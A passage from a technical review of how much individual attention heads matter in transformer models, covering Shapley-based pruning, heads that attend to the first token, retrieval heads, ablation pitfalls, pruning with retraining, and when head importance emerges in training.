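where $N$ is the set of all heads. This is the average over random orders described for AttAttr, and the fractions are the chances that exactly the heads in $S$ come before $h$.

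Shapley values give backup heads credit, but they don't show how many heads can be removed. Suppose a task needs any one of three identical heads. Removing a single head changes nothing, and each head has a Shapley value of 1/3. The same is true if the task needs any two of the three. But an engineer can delete two heads in the first case and only one in the second.

A model with 144 heads has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of heads, too many to compute Shapley values exactly. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) estimates the values from samples in multilingual models and calculates an upper bound for each. It removes every head whose upper bound is below zero, because such a head probably does harm on average, and doesn't retrain the model afterwards. This rule is more cautious than removing every head with a small effect, because a backup head has a positive value even if removing it alone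 does nothing. Three separate runs picked the same heads to remove.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies the same idea to how heads interact within a layer. Bouchaffra recorded the positions that received each head's largest attention weight on 500 maths problems. He defined the value of a group of heads as the entropy of their combined positions, which measures how unpredictable those positions are. By this measure, every group of three heads in all three models was redundant, meaning the heads shared more information than they added.

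The redundancy measured between heads in BERT's first layer may come from the sample size. Nearly every pair of heads shared 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The measure gives exactly this number whenever each head has a different sequence of positions for each of the 500 problems, even if the heads have nothing else in common. This makes the result hard to use as evidence that heads back each other up.

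The other problem is that Bouchaffra's pruning score favours duplicate heads. It starts with a head's own entropy and adds half of the information the head shares with each other head in its layer, whereas a Shapley value would subtract it. If two heads always attend to the same positions and each has an entropy of 1, the pair's entropy is also 1, so each head's Shapley value is 1/2, but its pruning score is 1.5.

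Pruning 20% of GPT-2's heads by this score raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. One plausible reason is that heads with very predictable attention get low scores, and some of those heads do little.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Attention weights must sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which in most current models is a marker with no meaning. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured how much attention each head gave to that marker in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They removed heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing heads that attended mostly to the marker hardly changed accuracy. Removing other heads had more varied effects and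 sometimes lowered accuracy.

In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every text. A head that put all its attention on that token would add little, because it would add the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text was about. Mean ablation would leave that vector in place, but zero ablation would remove it, and later layers may rely on it.

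Sok and colleagues also removed these heads in bulk, without any retraining. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests, seven of them besides MMLU:

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

Idleness is therefore a good explanation for why the first tenth or so of a model's heads look dispensable. The explanation is less clear at 25%, where Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 52.4% and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Heads that were harmless to remove one at a time clearly had a combined effect. Their fixed vectors may add up to something that later layers depend on, or some of the heads may not have been idle on other text.

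The second possibility matters because a head can attend to the first token on one text and do important work on another. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that heads that look up facts in long texts mostly attended to the first token when the model made up an answer instead of finding the right one. Sok and colleagues found that the heads with the highest scores kept attending to the marker as texts got longer, which suggests that many of them really are idle. But a short multiple-choice question is a poor way to tell an idle head from one with nothing to look up.

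### Tests that don't need the head

Wu and colleagues showed that testing only immediate answers can make important heads look safe to remove. They disabled the lookup heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and ran MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. When the model had to answer immediately, disabling either these heads or random ones made little difference. When it wrote out its reasoning first, disabling the lookup heads seriously hurt its performance because it kept losing track of information in the question.

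A test can also be too easy or too hard to show which heads matter. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic, where the model scored 0.0%, and on copying repeated sequences, where it scored 99.5%. If a model gets nothing right, removing a head can't lower its accuracy, so every head looks dispensable. When accuracy is near 100%, removing a head can make the model less confident in many of its answers without making any of them wrong.

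The same study found that a coding mistake can change which heads appear important. A naive implementation didn't remove the head's output before the output projection. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the corrected ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. With the corrected version, five heads had effects on copying that held up on new data and exceeded those of random heads from the same layers. It remained uncertain whether the five mattered only for copying.

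Narrow tests may also make heads look more alike than they are. *Interpretability in the Wild* notes that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that two parts can look redundant on a small slice of the training data. For example, the backup name movers can all supply the name when the main heads are removed, but they behave differently in the intact model and presumably have other uses on other text.

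This explanation does not fully fit results from OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues scored its heads on 14 tasks and found that many of the same heads were important, or unimportant, across tasks and regardless of how many worked examples the prompt contained. A ranking averaged over the 14 tasks also worked to varying degrees on two datasets that were not used to compute it. If each head simply mattered for its own task, the set of low-ranked heads should have changed more from task to task. But most of the tasks asked the model to choose among a few given answers, so they test a narrower range of abilities than one might expect from 14 tasks.

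### Heads with particular jobs

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked what the surviving heads do. They attached a gate $g_i$ to each of the 48 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model. They then continued training with a penalty on every open gate:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr).$$

The gates are random during training, and $P(g_i=0)$ is the probability that gate $i$ is fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

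On English-to-Russian news translation, the model kept 10 of the 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, it kept 4 and lost 0.25. The last heads to go mostly had a recognisable role:

- Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than one could by always guessing the most common distance between them.

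Voita and colleagues also found one head in the first layer that attended to rare words. In the subtitle model, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon one. With 17 heads left, that model still had heads for all these roles.

The survival of heads with identifiable roles is stronger evidence for specialisation than a pruning curve, because the roles are identified from attention patterns, while survival is determined by training. But it doesn't show that a head matters because of its role. The roles describe only where a head attends, and a head that attends to the previous word may also pass on something else about that word.

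In models that generate text, the best-known specialized heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Bansal and colleagues gave every head in OPT-66B a separate score for this ability, using repeated sequences of random tokens. Only a small set of heads scored well, and they partly overlapped with the heads that mattered on the 14 tasks, so induction explains some of the important heads but not all.

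Important heads are in different layers in different models. In OPT-66B they were mostly in the middle layers. Sheth and colleagues ablated each head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reasoning problems and found that a few heads in the first three layers, layers 11 to 14 and the last two layers had very large effects, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost none. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the important heads were in the first six layers, and effects were more even in the later ones. So a rule such as "keep the middle layers" would fail on some models.

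### Retrieval heads

The lookup heads that Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads are the clearest case in which a few heads account for most of an ability. To find them, they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it "copied", meaning that its largest attention weight fell on the token the model was about to write. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1.

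Disabling the top 50 heads, roughly 5% of a model, pushed every tested model's score on the task below 50%. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only some of the retrieval heads were disabled, models often gave part of the hidden sentence, mentioning the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. Each head evidently supplied only part of the answer, and the weaker ones could partly fill in for the stronger ones.

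The contrast was even sharper in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), where disabling about 84 detected heads eliminated recall, while disabling as many random heads had no effect. But a finer intervention left accuracy at 100% for all 30 top heads, because the task was too easy to show the effect of a small intervention. GPT-2's copying had the same ceiling problem.

The number of heads that matter depends on whether one counts them at a single step or across all steps. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored heads separately for each token the model generated. Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 retrieval heads at a typical step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at some point. The sets at consecutive steps overlapped only partly (average Jaccard index 0.28), as did the set at one step and the fixed list of the top 20 heads (0.35). A head can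 therefore have a low average score and still be one of the few that matter for a particular token.

Lin and colleagues then disabled the heads that were retrieving at each step, which did far more damage than disabling a similar number from the fixed list. As they disabled more of the retrieving heads, up to seven heads from the fixed list took over the copying, a form of self-repair, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% by the time 20 were disabled.

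The comparison favours the changing set because Lin and colleagues first ran the model, saw which heads were attending to the token it was about to generate, and then disabled those heads. The comparison shows that fixed lists miss heads, but not that a method without this advance knowledge could choose heads to keep better than a fixed list does.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) used the unequal importance of heads in training. It disabled a model's retrieval heads, collected the resulting answers, and trained the original model to prefer its normal answers over these. The gains on long texts were larger in models whose retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads. One would expect this if the concentration is a real property of the models, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

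### Removing heads and then training again

The 38 heads that Voita and colleagues deleted were not necessarily idle in the original model, because the encoder went on learning while the gates closed. Let $\theta$ be the model's trained weights and $m$ the mask that removes a set of heads. Ablation measures

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, m) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that all heads are on. Pruning with retraining aims for

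$$\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\theta', m) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathbf{1}).$$

Ablation tests whether the trained model uses the heads, while retraining tests whether a model could learn to do without them. The difference after retraining can't be larger than the difference from ablation alone on the same data, since keeping the old weights is one of the options.

A model can tolerate losing many more heads if it is retrained. Michel and colleagues kept 20% of their encoder's heads without retraining, and BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. Voita and colleagues kept 21% with retraining and lost 0.15 BLEU. Retraining is the most obvious difference between the experiments, but it may not account for the whole gap, because the models, languages and selection methods also differed.

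Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder couldn't take over the work of the deleted heads. The surviving encoder heads or the encoder's feed-forward layers still could. The roles of the surviving heads therefore describe what a small encoder needs, which may be more than those heads did before the deletion.

They also report that training with the same small number of heads from the start gave results 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU worse. So most of the heads weren't needed for good translation even during training, though having them helped a little. As noted in the discussion of pruning curves, random subsets of BERT retrain about as well as subsets chosen by score, which also suggests that most heads aren't needed.

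Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, found that only a few heads in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B contributed much to the right answer on a long-text lookup task. They kept full attention for the heads most critical to lookup and gave the rest linear attention, which takes less computation on long texts but is worse at finding exact tokens. After retraining, a model with seven linear heads for every full one matched the long-text performance of a model that had replaced whole layers, with three linear layers for every full one.

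That is a practical use of the differences in importance between heads, but the other seven-eighths of the heads are still useful in a simpler form, and the model could adapt to the change during retraining.

### When the inequality appears during training

To find out how heads become unequal in importance, Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after every epoch of training. After the first and second epochs, BLEU fell linearly as they removed more heads. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. They conclude that heads start out about equally important, and that the important ones become fixed early in training, but not immediately.

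The early straight line may instead reflect gradient scores that were close to random in the first epochs. Pruning by such scores would also give a steady decline, even if some heads already mattered far more than others. Removing many random sets of heads, all of the same size, would help show whether the heads were equally important. Every set should do about the same damage if they were, whereas if a few heads mattered far more, the damage should depend heavily on whether a set includes them. The later result is more reliable, because a ranking must carry some information to find so many heads that can be removed with little damage.

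Losing 10% to 15% of BLEU is still a clear drop in quality, and the experiment used only one small model. The result makes a gradual division of labour among heads plausible but doesn't explain why training leads to it.

### One head with 97% of the score

Sometimes a few heads dominate partly because of how researchers measure importance. Mishra scored the heads of four models by the loss on the final answer, which is almost flat because the written reasoning already contains the answer. In the two models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, the top head accounted for 96.9% and 99.6% of the total score, compared with 26.0% and 59.8% in the two ordinary instruction-following models.

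A flat target, such as the loss when the model is already confident, exaggerates the differences between heads. In the earlier example, the right answer leads by 7.3 logits and one head contributes 10 logits to that lead. Suppose that 335 other heads contribute 0.1 each and the rest of the network reduces the lead to 7.3. Removing the big head raises the loss by 2.76, while removing any one of the others raises it by 0.00007. If each head is removed separately and the rises in loss are added up, the big head accounts for 99% of the total, although it makes only 23% of the heads' combined logit contribution.

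The flat target probably inflated the top head's share in Mishra's models, but the head was unusual to begin with. It ranked first in every sample of scoring data, and also when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens, where the loss isn't flat. It was at the same position in both models, although one is more than four times the size of the other.

Mishra then removed that one head and tested the models on 500 maths problems:

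| Model | Intact | Top head removed | Points lost when removing one random early-layer head (three draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.4% | 2.6% | −0.4, 3.2, −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.8% | 1.4% | 1.2, −1.8, 45.4 |

In the smaller model, the top head looks exceptional. In the larger one, removing a random head from the early layers lowered the score by 45.4 points, so the top head may be just one of several essential early heads. Mishra draws no conclusion from either result. Three random heads are too few to show the typical effect of removing a head, and the models may have stopped producing readable answers, in which case the lower scores would be weak evidence about reasoning. Mishra proposes comparing the top head with 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers and checking whether the pruned model still writes its answers in the expected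 format.
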